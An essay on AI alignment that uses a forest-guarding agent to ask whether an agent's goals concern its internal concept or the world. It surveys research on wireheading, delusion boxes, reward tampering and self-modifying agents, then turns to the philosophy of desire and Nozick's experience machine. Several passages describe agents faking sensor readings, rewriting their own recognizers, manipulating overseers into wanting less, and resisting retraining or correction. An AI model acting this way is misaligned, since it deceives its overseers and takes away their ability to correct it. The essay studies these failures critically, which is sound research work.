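# Whether an agent's goals concern its own concept of the goal or outcomes in the world, and what this means for AI alignment

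## An agent that wants to save a forest

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. It rests on an older question of what a goal is about. Someone who wants a forest to survive uses her idea of a surviving forest to compare plans, because next year's forest does not exist yet. One could say that she wants her idea to be satisfied, or that she wants the trees to live and needs an idea of them to want anything for them. People can go through life without choosing between these descriptions, but that is harder for the designer of an artificial agent. A machine may be able to change its own cameras, memory and goals, and then the choice of description affects what the designer should expect it to do.

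Suppose a conservation trust puts an AI agent in charge of a forest and asks it to keep the forest standing. The agent gets satellite images and readings from smoke detectors and microphones. It can send orders to fire crews, pay guards and fly drones. Once a month an inspector walks through the forest and types in a score. These scores shaped what the agent learned during training.

### The parts

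The forest is a physical thing that rain, fire and chainsaws act on. Sensors turn a little of its light, heat and sound into lists of numbers, called readings, and the agent receives no other information about the forest.

From the readings and the record of its own actions, the agent builds a *world-model*, a learned internal representation of the world that predicts what would follow from a possible action in a given situation. Most of what the model contains is absent from the readings. For example, the agent infers trees because they explain the pixels. A quantity that can only be inferred, never directly observed, is a *latent variable*, and John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), argues that most of what people value is of this kind. He notes that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed. Abram Demski (2021), in *The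 Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, explains that such a variable is put into a model because it fits the data better or makes the model shorter or faster to run. None of those reasons guarantees that the variable corresponds to a single thing in the world. His example is depression, which people discuss as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists take it to be a set of phenomena that reinforce one another.

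One latent variable in the agent's model is "the forest is standing". This variable is a *concept*, a part of the world-model that represents a kind of thing or state. The agent uses evidence to estimate its value. It might assign a 97 per cent probability to the forest standing now, and 80 per cent to it standing in ten years if nobody clears the undergrowth. A *recognizer* is the mechanism that applies the concept. It takes in a situation, a plan or a signal and returns a *verdict* on whether this counts as success. The agent has a recognizer inside it, and the inspector is another one outside it.

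People often confuse the two remaining parts. The *value function* is the agent's learned numerical estimate of how good a situation, plan or thought is. The *reward signal* is the number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken what the agent just did or thought. Here, the inspector's keystrokes produce the signal, which leads to small changes in the value function. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes (2021) describes the reward function as a thing in the world, the agent's desires as attached to pieces of its world-model, and a training rule as continually working to bring the two into line. The rule is crude because, in his sketch, when the reward differs from what the agent predicted, it may simply adjust the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

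### How the agent plans

In Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent uses experience to adjust its rule for choosing actions, so as to improve the reward it receives over time. A model-based learner does this using a world-model. Say the agent is considering a firebreak along the northern ridge. It runs its world-model forward to predict what would happen, and in most runs the August fires stop at the ridge. It then evaluates that future by scoring it with its value function. It does the same for a second drone and for doing nothing, and chooses the plan with the highest score. If a fire then jumps the ridge, the agent uses the new readings to update its world-model. If the inspector's score differs from what the agent expected, it uses the difference to update its value function.

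The agent does not use the reward signal to choose a plan. By Byrnes's definition, it cannot check how much reward the true reward function would give an imagined plan, and can only learn about the function by seeing it in action. He concludes that such a planner is trying to do something, but in general not to "maximize the reward signal". This is even clearer after training. When people called the lying and cheating of o3, an OpenAI model, "reward hacking", Byrnes objected in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that their examples came from deployment, where there is no reward to get apart from the occasional user rating.

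Today's language models are not built with separate components for a world-model and a value function. But *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from the agent's behaviour rule. So capable systems of quite different design also have a world-model. The proof does not settle whether they also contain something that deserves to be called a value function.

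### Four things the goal could be about

Suppose the agent does its job well for ten years. At least four different goals are consistent with its behavior, and for each goal there is a plan that would achieve it but none of the others.

The agent may have wanted the readings or the reward. It can then feed itself a loop of old summer images and enter the inspector's score itself while loggers clear the hills. Its world-model includes the loop and represents the trees as gone, so a recognizer that judges the modelled situation returns a bad verdict. The agent is *wireheading*, which means obtaining the reward or the favourable verdict by altering what produces it, without bringing about the intended outcome. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres.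 An agent can usually wirehead in several ways. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a person presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot on a plate. The AI could make fake apricots that fool her, seize the button, change what it senses when someone presses the button, or take over the reward channel itself.

The agent may have wanted a favourable verdict from its own recognizer. If so, it can retrain the recognizer to classify a bare hillside as a forest. The verdict is then good, but the cameras show stumps, the inspector records a zero, and the agent's own model still represents the forest as felled.

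The goal might instead be a state of the agent's concept, in which its model marks "the forest is standing" as true. The agent then writes that entry into its own memory and prevents new evidence from changing it. A recognizer that consults the model would now approve too, so the plan would also satisfy the goal of getting the recognizer's approval. To satisfy only the goal about the model, the agent would also have to switch the recognizer off. That case is contrived, and in practice an agent's beliefs and its recognizer's verdicts are closely linked.

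Finally, the goal may have been about the forest itself. Suppose the money that runs the agent and its sensors could instead pay for enough guards to protect every hectare for fifty years. The agent spends the money on guards and shuts down. The forest survives, although there are no more readings, reward, verdict or belief.

### With a concept, or about it

To arrive at that last plan, the agent would predict the forest's future with its world-model, apply its concept of a standing forest to the prediction, and score the result. It would use the concept to choose the plan, even though the concept would no longer exist by the time the plan succeeded. So it seems that an agent can use a concept to compute its goal without the goal being about the concept, just as a carpenter who measures a table with a ruler learns about the table.

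This is possible because a good world-model contains the agent too. It has separate entries for "the forest is standing", "I believe that the forest is standing" and "my recognizer returns a yes", so it can predict a future in which the forest is gone but the belief and the yes remain. Which plan the agent chooses depends on which entry its value function attaches to. Byrnes thinks an agent that knows about its own reward signal may come to value it. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (the agent wants more reward, other things equal) from a strong one (it cares only about reward). So far as the comparison with human hedonism holds, he thinks almost everybody has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. He suggests this is partly because learned values tend to stay attached to the concepts they first attached to. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. Years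 later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too, but by then she already expects the reward, so nothing pushes her to start wanting the brain signals.

Hibbard gives an example from his own kitchen. He cannot see his dogs, but he is confident of where they are, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. He judges how happy they are from this mental model, not from what he sees. Because he wants the dogs to be well, he will also act to avoid delusions about them. He proposed building AI agents the same way, with a utility function (a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes) that takes the agent's inferred model as input instead of its raw observations. Formal work partly supports this. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function is over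 the inner state, but does if it is over reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect that an agent that scores plans by its present reward function will have no interest in tampering with later ones.

An agent whose goal is defined over its model of the world can still learn the wrong goal. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges from examples that people have labelled. A classifier that takes the camera feed as input will accept a video of a bridge, while one that takes the modelled physical situation as input can reject the video because there is no bridge. But "the situations that people labelled as bridges" fits the training examples at least as well as "bridges" does, and more examples cannot rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be labelled both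 as a bridge and as not a bridge. Similarly, the forest agent could end up with a goal about the forests that its inspector approved in training, which would be the wrong goal even though it is about the world.

A blunter objection is that an agent with access only to its model of the world can only want things in that model. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* makes the best case for this. A planner searches through states of its model for high predicted reward, and the outside world improves only so far as the model matches it. Hard searching makes that match less reliable, because the top-scoring plan is disproportionately likely to be one that the model gets wrong. When strong chess engines play each other, for example, each sometimes rates its own position as slightly better, so at least one must be wrong. The essay adds that an agent could know exactly how its model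 differs from reality and might still optimize the model, because it uses its current model and values to decide whether to make corrections. Even so, the essay does not conclude that such an agent will wirehead, because the agent may foresee that endless, indiscriminate reward would overwrite its other goals, and count that as a mistake.

Much of this is right, and Hibbard concedes a good part of it. He writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that one would ideally define utility directly on the state of the environment. But agents have only the models they infer, so the best one can do is define utility on the model, and errors in the model become errors in the utility. The weak step is from "it computes on a map" to "it wants only things in the map". Every agent that plans computes on a map. If that made every goal a goal about maps, the agent that signs away its own running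 costs and the agent that edits its memory would have the same goal, yet they plainly do different things.

Still, the behaviour of two imagined agents is weak evidence for a distinction between computing with a concept and having a goal about it. Wentworth shares the intuition that he wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him, but he thinks nobody has a good account of what makes a latent variable point to something in the world. Some latent variables, such as one for ghosts, point to nothing. Until someone supplies such an account, the distinction is a claim to be tested.

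### Where it starts to matter

A weak agent would behave the same way under any of these goals. If all it can do is send out fire crews, then keeping the forest standing is the only way to get good readings, a good score, a good verdict and a favourable belief. Arbital describes a toy version of this problem, which nobody had tested when the page was published. During training, limits on the agent's actions hold some features of its environment at zero, and while they stay at zero, the reward corresponds exactly to the apricot being on the plate. Once the limits are removed, the agent can change those features, and some of its new actions earn reward more easily without producing an apricot. One would expect an agent from standard training to switch to those actions, even though its earlier behaviour may have been identical to that of an agent that wanted apricots.

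Real systems may well have mixed motives. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mainly considers an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because of its drive to score well, and describes this as "somewhat similar to the current situation".

A capable agent can alter its overseers as well as its sensors. In what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, a system that tries to satisfy human values while still unsure what they are has an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. The forest agent, for example, might persuade the trust to be content with a golf course and a few oaks.

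The agent can also alter itself or prevent others from altering it. Even an agent that cares about the trees may be hard to correct. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if something in his brain made him gradually stop loving his children. He expects an agent that understands its own training process to sabotage that process by default, unless it has come to like and endorse it. An agent that wants the forest to live has a reason to block any retraining that would leave it indifferent to the forest, even when the trust has spotted a mistake in what the agent takes a forest to be.

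## Goals over signals, over verdicts and over the modelled world

When the forest agent considers a plan $a$, its world-model gives a probability $B(s \mid a)$ to each state $s$ the world might end up in. Each state describes the whole world, including the agent and its equipment. The agent assigns a number to each state, multiplies it by the state's probability and adds up the results. Agents with identical world-models can all plan this way and still have different goals, because they base the numbers on different things.

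A *signal agent* gets it from the readings or reward that it will receive. If $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving the signal $r$ in state $s$, the agent values a plan at

$$V_{\text{signal}}(a)=\sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r$$

A *verdict agent* gets the number from its own recognizer, in whatever condition the recognizer will be by then. Let $g_s$ stand for the recognizer as it exists in state $s$, and $m_s$ for the world-model that it will have to judge:

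$$V_{\text{verdict}}(a)=\sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,g_s(m_s)$$

A *state agent* takes the utility function that it has while planning, $u_{\text{now}}$, and applies it to the predicted state itself:

$$V_{\text{state}}(a)=\sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u_{\text{now}}(s)$$

The signal and state formulas come from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the two agents the RL agent and the utility agent. The verdict and state formulas look almost alike, but they differ in what a plan can change. A plan can change $g_s$, because the recognizer is part of the state that the plan brings about, but not $u_{\text{now}}$, because the agent finishes scoring the plan before it acts.

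### Five plans for one forest

Suppose the forest covers 100 hectares and the agent can afford only one plan. If it pays for guards, 80 hectares will survive. If it spends the money on anything else, loggers will leave 10 hectares. For simplicity, assume the agent predicts all of this with certainty.

| Plan | Hectares standing | Hectares the camera will show | Future recognizer's verdict | Score by the present concept |
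|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guard the forest | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B: put a photograph before the camera | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| C: rewrite the recognizer to output "saved" | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| D: make oneself believe the forest is intact | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The signal agent picks B. The verdict agent picks C or D, whichever is easier. It rejects B because B fools the camera but not the recognizer. The state agent picks A. It can predict that plan C would produce a verdict of 100, but the verdict doesn't affect its choice because its utility function counts trees.

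In a further plan, E, the agent keeps 5 hectares of real trees and covers the rest with plastic ones, which its concept of a standing forest happens to count as trees. The row for E would be 5, 100, 100, 100. The state agent now picks E instead of A, which leaves fewer living trees than any other plan on the list. The other two agents would also be content with E, though each likes another option equally.

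This failure differs from a mistaken belief. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. A better world-model would prevent that error. But the forest agent may already know exactly what polymer its trees are made of, so a better world-model would only help it install them faster. Judging plans by its present concept keeps the agent from tampering with its recognizer or its beliefs, but it doesn't correct the concept, and a thorough search through plans is likely to find cases where the concept is wrong.

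### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general form of Plan B. It puts a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment, which converts each observation from the environment into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. They ask which of four such agents would use the box.

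The reinforcement-learning agent would use the box, programming it to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It need not be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent expects without it. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once $P$ passes $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.8, this threshold is about 83 per cent.

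The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It earns one point for reaching its goal, and the point is halved for every step it takes. Its utility function depends only on its observations, so it has the box play the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If this takes three steps and reaching the goal without the box takes ten, Ring and Orseau's inequality implies that the agent will prefer the box even if it assigns a probability only slightly above 1 in 128 to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, uses the box to make its observations trivially predictable.

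The remaining agent, the knowledge-seeking agent, gains utility as it rules out possible environments. A picture that it programmed itself rules out nothing about the world behind the box, so it has to look at that world. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent cannot fake knowledge as it can fake reward. In their paper, Ring and Orseau argue only that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its environment, will not *consistently* use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results statements with arguments because not all of them come with rigorous proofs.

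I still wouldn't put a knowledge-seeking agent in charge of the forest. It would leave the camera alone, but it might burn down a ridge to learn how fire spreads there.

A deluded agent may still be harmful. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, which blinds them, but the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that in a simplified case, where the only alternative program always does the same thing, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A forest agent with a photograph in front of its camera might still have good reason to keep people away from the camera.

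### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard offered his model-based utility functions as an answer to results like these. His agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given the history $h$ of its actions and observations. The model contains hidden states that the agent never observes. Utility is then an average over the possible histories $z$ of those hidden states:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z} P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

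He works this through in a tiny world of three hidden on-off variables that influence one another. Two displays show the agent two of the variables, and it scores a point whenever it sets a switch to match the third. Its delusion box is an override that lets it choose what the displays show.

The agent can learn that there is more to the world than its displays. Without interference, the displays repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combined states, so there must be a third variable. If the agent uses the override for a moment and then releases it, the displays usually resume the cycle at the step they would have reached anyway, so something hidden must have kept changing during the override. Hibbard wrote a short program that tested 1,458 candidate explanations of the simplest possible form. Only the true rules fitted, in two versions that differ in the order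 of two terms.

At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the world departs from its cycle, so the agent has to keep watching to match the third variable. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, it will be right 99 per cent of the time with the override off and 50 per cent with it on, so it leaves the override off. In a second example, where the agent has to predict a variable it can see, the corresponding figures are 87.5 and 50 per cent.

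Hibbard acknowledges that these are demonstrations by example. They are also a little special, because both agents earn utility by knowing something and their actions don't affect the hidden variables. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would have no further reason to look. The forest agent has a more direct reason to decline the photograph, since it adds no trees to the modelled forest and uses up the money for guards. If the photograph were free and the agent had nothing left to learn from the camera, it would be indifferent to the photograph rather than averse to it.

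The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so she can only supply a description for the agent to match against the model later. In the toy world, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". For a real agent, Hibbard suggests text, images and recordings, and gives the example of a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. He admits that the description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about that world to avoid this.

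I think that is optimistic, even for forests. A model learned from satellite images might have variables for canopy cover, biomass and the colour of the hillside in June, but none that corresponds to a forest. A description can also match exactly one variable that is the wrong one, as in plan E, where "trees" matches "green, tree-shaped objects".

Hibbard later rewrote the utility function with two arguments:

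$$u_{\text{proc}}(h_m,h)=\text{proc}(\lambda(h_m))(h)$$

Here $\lambda(h_m)$ is the model the agent has learned from its history up to moment $m$. The procedure $\text{proc}$ finds the described thing in that model and returns a utility function, which scores the possible future $h$. The notation separates the evidence that fixes what the goal means from the future the agent is scoring. If the agent instead relearned its model inside every imagined future, it might favour futures full of misleading experiences.

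When the goal depends on what people value, a third argument specifies the time from which the agent takes their values. Hibbard sets it to the present. His agent models a person as she is now, lets the simulated person explore a possible future, and asks her to rate it between 0 and 1. This agent gains nothing by persuading the conservation trust to prefer a golf course, because the ratings come from models of the trust's members as they are now.

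### Which utility function judges the future

Plan C changes the agent rather than its view of the world. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their own utility function or their *policy*, the rule by which they choose actions. In one example, a program that plays chess by submitting its moves as text discovers a bug that lets it instead submit a command setting its utility function to a constant 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

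Write $u_t$ for the utility function that the agent has at time $t$, $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then:

$$Q^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

The *ignorant* agent scores every step with its present utility function:

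$$Q^{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The *realistic* agent does so too, but makes a different forecast:

$$Q^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

In the "same" forecast, the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions, however the agent modifies itself. In the "actual" forecast, the policy that results from those modifications chooses them.

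Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant utility function is optimal for the hedonistic agent, whatever else it does in the world. The agent then gets the highest value any plan could have, $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if it plays chess badly. Correctly foreseeing how its altered self will act is not enough to prevent this. They suggest that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, though it might instead not mind being switched off. The verdict agent in the forest resembles a one-step version of this agent.

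The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that it assigns a plan the same value whichever self-modification the plan includes, as long as its policies ignore past modifications. This indifference can be unsafe. Suppose a software update would wipe the forest agent's recognizer but save enough electricity to protect one more hectare. The ignorant agent predicts that it will go on guarding as before, so it values the update at 81 hectares and installs it. It then stops guarding, and 10 hectares are left.

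The realistic agent would reject the update. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Suppose that at any step the agent picked a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so this choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent would not have made it. Hibbard's earlier result of this kind assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, whereas Everitt and colleagues allow it to break ties in any way.

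The paper acknowledges that part of this is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula is more or less the definition of doing well by the original utility function. It also assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do. The theorem covers only situations that the agent could reach by its own choices. The same stability would also make the agent resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function.

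The theorem shows that the chess agent will leave its utility function alone. It does not show that the agent will leave the chess program alone, and the agent might alter that program so that it reports a win. This limit, given in a footnote, is the one that matters most for the forest. A realistic forest agent whose utility function only reads the camera would reject plan C and pick plan B. Hibbard's proposal concerns the utility function's inputs, and the realistic formula concerns which utility function scores the future. These are separate design choices, and both must be right for an agent to pick plan A.

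### Reward as evidence

Even a utility function over states can favour delusion if the delusion is part of the state. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter divide a state into an *inner state*, such as the forest or the chessboard, and a *self-delusion function* $d_s$, which describes what the agent has done to its reward channel. An inspector looks at the state and enters an honest score $\check r$ on a keypad, and the agent receives $r=d_s(\check r)$. If nobody has tampered with the channel, $d_s$ returns the honest score. If the agent has jammed the keypad, $d_s$ turns every score into 100. A designer could easily write a utility function that takes in the whole state and returns $d_s(\check r)$, and an agent with that function would jam the keypad. Their result that the agent has no incentive to delude itself therefore requires the utility function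 to ignore $d_s$.

Writing such a function by hand is hard, so they have the agent learn it, treating reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate $u$ and updates it when a reward arrives. In the simplest version, the agent still ends up maximizing reward. Once it has received reward $r$ in state $s$, only candidates that give $s$ a utility of exactly $r$ remain, so the expected utility of the state always equals the reward.

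Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report +1, the rigged reading leaves only the hypothesis that losing is good, so the plan scores 1. The agent has chosen what to believe about its goal because that makes the goal easy to satisfy.

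Everitt and Hutter block this with a rule about which actions the agent may consider. In every state that an action might lead to, the agent's forecast of the reward it will observe has to agree with the forecast that follows from its current beliefs about the utility function. The cheating plan breaks the rule, since the agent is certain of observing +1 while its beliefs about the utility function give +1 a probability of only one-third. For any action that passes, the value comes down to

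$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is now worth −1/3, and the neutral position has the highest value. In a toy model with five inner states and four self-delusion functions, the ordinary reward-maximizer always chose the delusion that reports the top reward of 3. For the constrained agent, the rule left only undeluded states to choose from under most settings.

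The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree wherever nobody has tampered, and how to guarantee that in general is an open question. One candidate hypothesis, "utility is whatever the reward channel reports", fits every reward the agent could ever receive, which is the same problem as with Demski's labelled bridges. An agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight at the start may still jam the keypad.

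### Can the agent satisfy its goal by altering its map?

There is an old argument that all this care is wasted, because any agent that plans with a map can get everything it wants by altering the map. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agent works out from its map, and from nothing else, whether it has reached its goal.
2. So it has reached its goal whenever that computation returns a yes.
3. Altering the map, or the rule that reads the map, makes the computation return a yes, and costs less than saving a forest.
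4. A capable agent takes the cheapest way to reach its goal.

The conclusion is that a capable forest agent will edit its beliefs or its recognizer and let the forest go.

The agent has only its model of the world to go on. It is also fair to assume that a capable agent could edit itself easily. Everitt and colleagues assume much more, letting their agents make any self-modification at any step. And we would expect an agent that maximizes to take the easiest route to its goal.

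The second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a plan is good if the agent's *present* computation returns a yes when run on the future the plan leads to, or that a plan is good if some computation inside the agent *will* return a yes in that future. The argument needs the second meaning, which is true of the verdict agent, so the argument is sound for that agent. The state agent chooses by the first meaning. It runs its present concept on the future in which it has rewritten the recognizer, gets 10 hectares, and moves on to the next plan.

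The same distinction applies to a simple program that searches for a number whose square is 1,369. The program tests 12 against that equation and rejects it, even if printing 12 would lead somebody to edit the program so that it searched for a number whose square is 144.

The agent's present computation is physical too, but the agent will choose to tamper with it only if tampering comes out on top in a comparison the agent makes before it has tampered with anything. A power surge could still flip the relevant bit without the agent having any reason to flip it.

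A better reply is that any map is consistent with many different worlds. If the agent can't use its model to tell a forest from a very good imitation, it will accept the imitation, however carefully it applies its present concept. I think this is the important truth in the argument, but it leads to something like plan E, in which the agent goes out and changes the hillside, rather than to C or D.

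The state agent escapes the argument only under certain assumptions, including that it has an accurate model of itself. If its model omits that its future actions depend on its recognizer, it is an ignorant agent and may install the ruinous update. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. Their theorem assumes that the agent knows the effects of self-modification, and they leave open how it would learn them.

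The agent also has to use its present utility function to score every step of a plan, even the distant ones. If a designer lets the future utility function score those steps instead, the agent becomes hedonistic. A designer could easily do this by accident, for example by writing code that calls "the current goal" at each simulated step when the simulation has changed that goal.

The last assumption is that the goal does not shape the agent's beliefs. Hibbard's formula for choosing a model considers only how well the model explains the history and how probable it was beforehand, not utility. Everitt and colleagues likewise assume that self-modification leaves the agent's beliefs about the environment unchanged. This separation is not guaranteed in a system that learns its predictions and its preferences from the same training signal. Suppose such training has biased the forest agent's predictions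 toward what it wants, so that it forecasts 90 surviving hectares under plan C when only 10 would survive. It will then rewrite its recognizer and let the loggers in, even though it correctly applies its present concept of a standing forest, because the state agent's formula ranks plan C best given that forecast.

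## What a desire is about

An agent that scores plans by its present concept of a forest has a reason not to tamper with its beliefs or its recognizer, but that doesn't settle what the concept refers to. Philosophers of mind have long argued about the same question in humans, whose desires also depend on something in the head.

### The state and its content

Suppose Nora wants tea. Her desire is some state of her brain, perhaps the firing of a group of neurons, which philosophers call the *vehicle* of the desire. The *content* of the desire is what would have to happen to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories treat the content as a conceivable state of affairs. The word "tea" doesn't identify one, because Nora might want to own a cup of tea, drink one someday or drink one soon, and these are different desires.

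The vehicle is in Nora's head now, while the tea-drinking, if it happens, will happen in the kitchen in ten minutes. Concluding that Nora wants something in her head because her desire is there would be the same mistake as concluding that an agent wants only things in its map because it uses a map to plan.

The word "satisfied" is also easy to misread. A desire is satisfied when the thing it is for comes about, while a person feels satisfied when she thinks it has. Suppose a woman wants her brother to survive a shipwreck. If he reaches an island but she dies before the news arrives, her desire is satisfied, though she never knows it. If he drowns and a false telegram reports him safe, she feels relieved, but her desire is not satisfied. Theories of well-being disagree about such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes standard desire-satisfactionism,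 in which well-being depends only on whether the world matches what a person wants, from a subjective version, in which it depends on whether she believes it does. According to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, welfare economists first used people's desires as an indirect measure of their states of mind, and later took the satisfaction of preferences to be well-being itself.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a brain state a desire. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Galen Strawson holds that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be the case. Timothy Schroeder holds that it is to use representations of the thing in reward-based learning. Although these two theories give central roles to pleasure and representations, on both of them what Nora desires is to drink tea.

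Psychological hedonists hold that people want only pleasure for its own sake. They may be right, but they need evidence about what people want. Motives can also be mixed. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly.

### Direction of fit

Since Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers have distinguished beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, whereas people satisfy a desire by changing the world to match it. A belief is like a note that reads "The north gate is locked", and a desire is like one that reads "Lock the north gate". If the gate is open, someone can correct the first note by crossing it out, but the only way to comply with the second is to lock the gate.

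In these terms, a forest agent that edits its own beliefs has only made a false statement. If it edits its desire so that it wants stumps, it has rewritten the instruction without complying with it.

But a desire's direction of fit does not show what the desire is about. Someone who wants to believe that the gate is locked can also satisfy that desire by changing part of the world, since their own mind is part of the world. Wanting only a favourable verdict is likewise a desire with the normal direction of fit, though its object is unusual.

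Philosophers also disagree about what the metaphor means. Some read it as a claim that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires, which sounds odd when the desire is an arsonist's wish to start a fire. Others read it as a causal claim that desires tend to bring about what would satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus, and *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) lists the whole idea among its "dogmas" for readers to examine.

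### The experience machine

In the 1970s, Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment that separates getting something from seeming to get it. A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to write a great novel, or to love someone and be loved, while you float in a tank. It never malfunctions, and once inside you forget having chosen it. In his 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life, and everybody else is offered a machine too, so you don't need to stay out to help others.

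As an argument about desire, it goes like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel at least as good as life outside, and would seem just as real.
2. Somebody who wanted only experiences for their own sake, and who understood the offer, would accept it.
3. Many people who understand the offer refuse it.
4. So many people want something other than experiences for its own sake.

Nozick's argument became famous as an attack on hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. To refute hedonism, the argument needs a further step from what people want to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this step as invalid as a deduction but more plausible as an inference to the best explanation. A claim about the content of desires doesn't need this step.

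In a reply that bears on premise 2, Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Even if it does, how a desire arose can differ from what it is about. A man may have grown fond of a dog because it cheered him up and now want the dog to be well. A more modest version of the reply is harder to dismiss. The prospect of plugging in is upsetting, and somebody who cared only about experiences might refuse in order to avoid that distress, as people put off going to the dentist.

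Surveys can test premise 3. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year students a version of Nozick's question, and 66 preferred reality. When asked why, about a third of those who preferred reality gave reasons that in effect rejected the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard suspected *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. In an experiment published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and then asked whether they would leave. Their life outside the machine differed between versions. In one they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, in another they were millionaires in Monaco, and in a third he stressed only that life outside was nothing like the one they knew.

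Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. In his story, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now stay in one or the other for good, and the students say which is better for him, ignoring his family and society.

| Who chooses, and from where | Life outside the machine | Share choosing the machine |
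|---|---|---|
| Oneself, from reality (Weijers) | One's present life | 16% |
| Oneself, from inside (De Brigard) | Prison | 87% |
| Oneself, from inside (De Brigard) | A millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |
| Oneself, from inside (De Brigard) | Unlike one's life so far | 59% |
| For Boris, from half and half (Weijers) | Much less enjoyable | 55% |
| For Boris, from half and half (Rowland) | Equally enjoyable | 10% |

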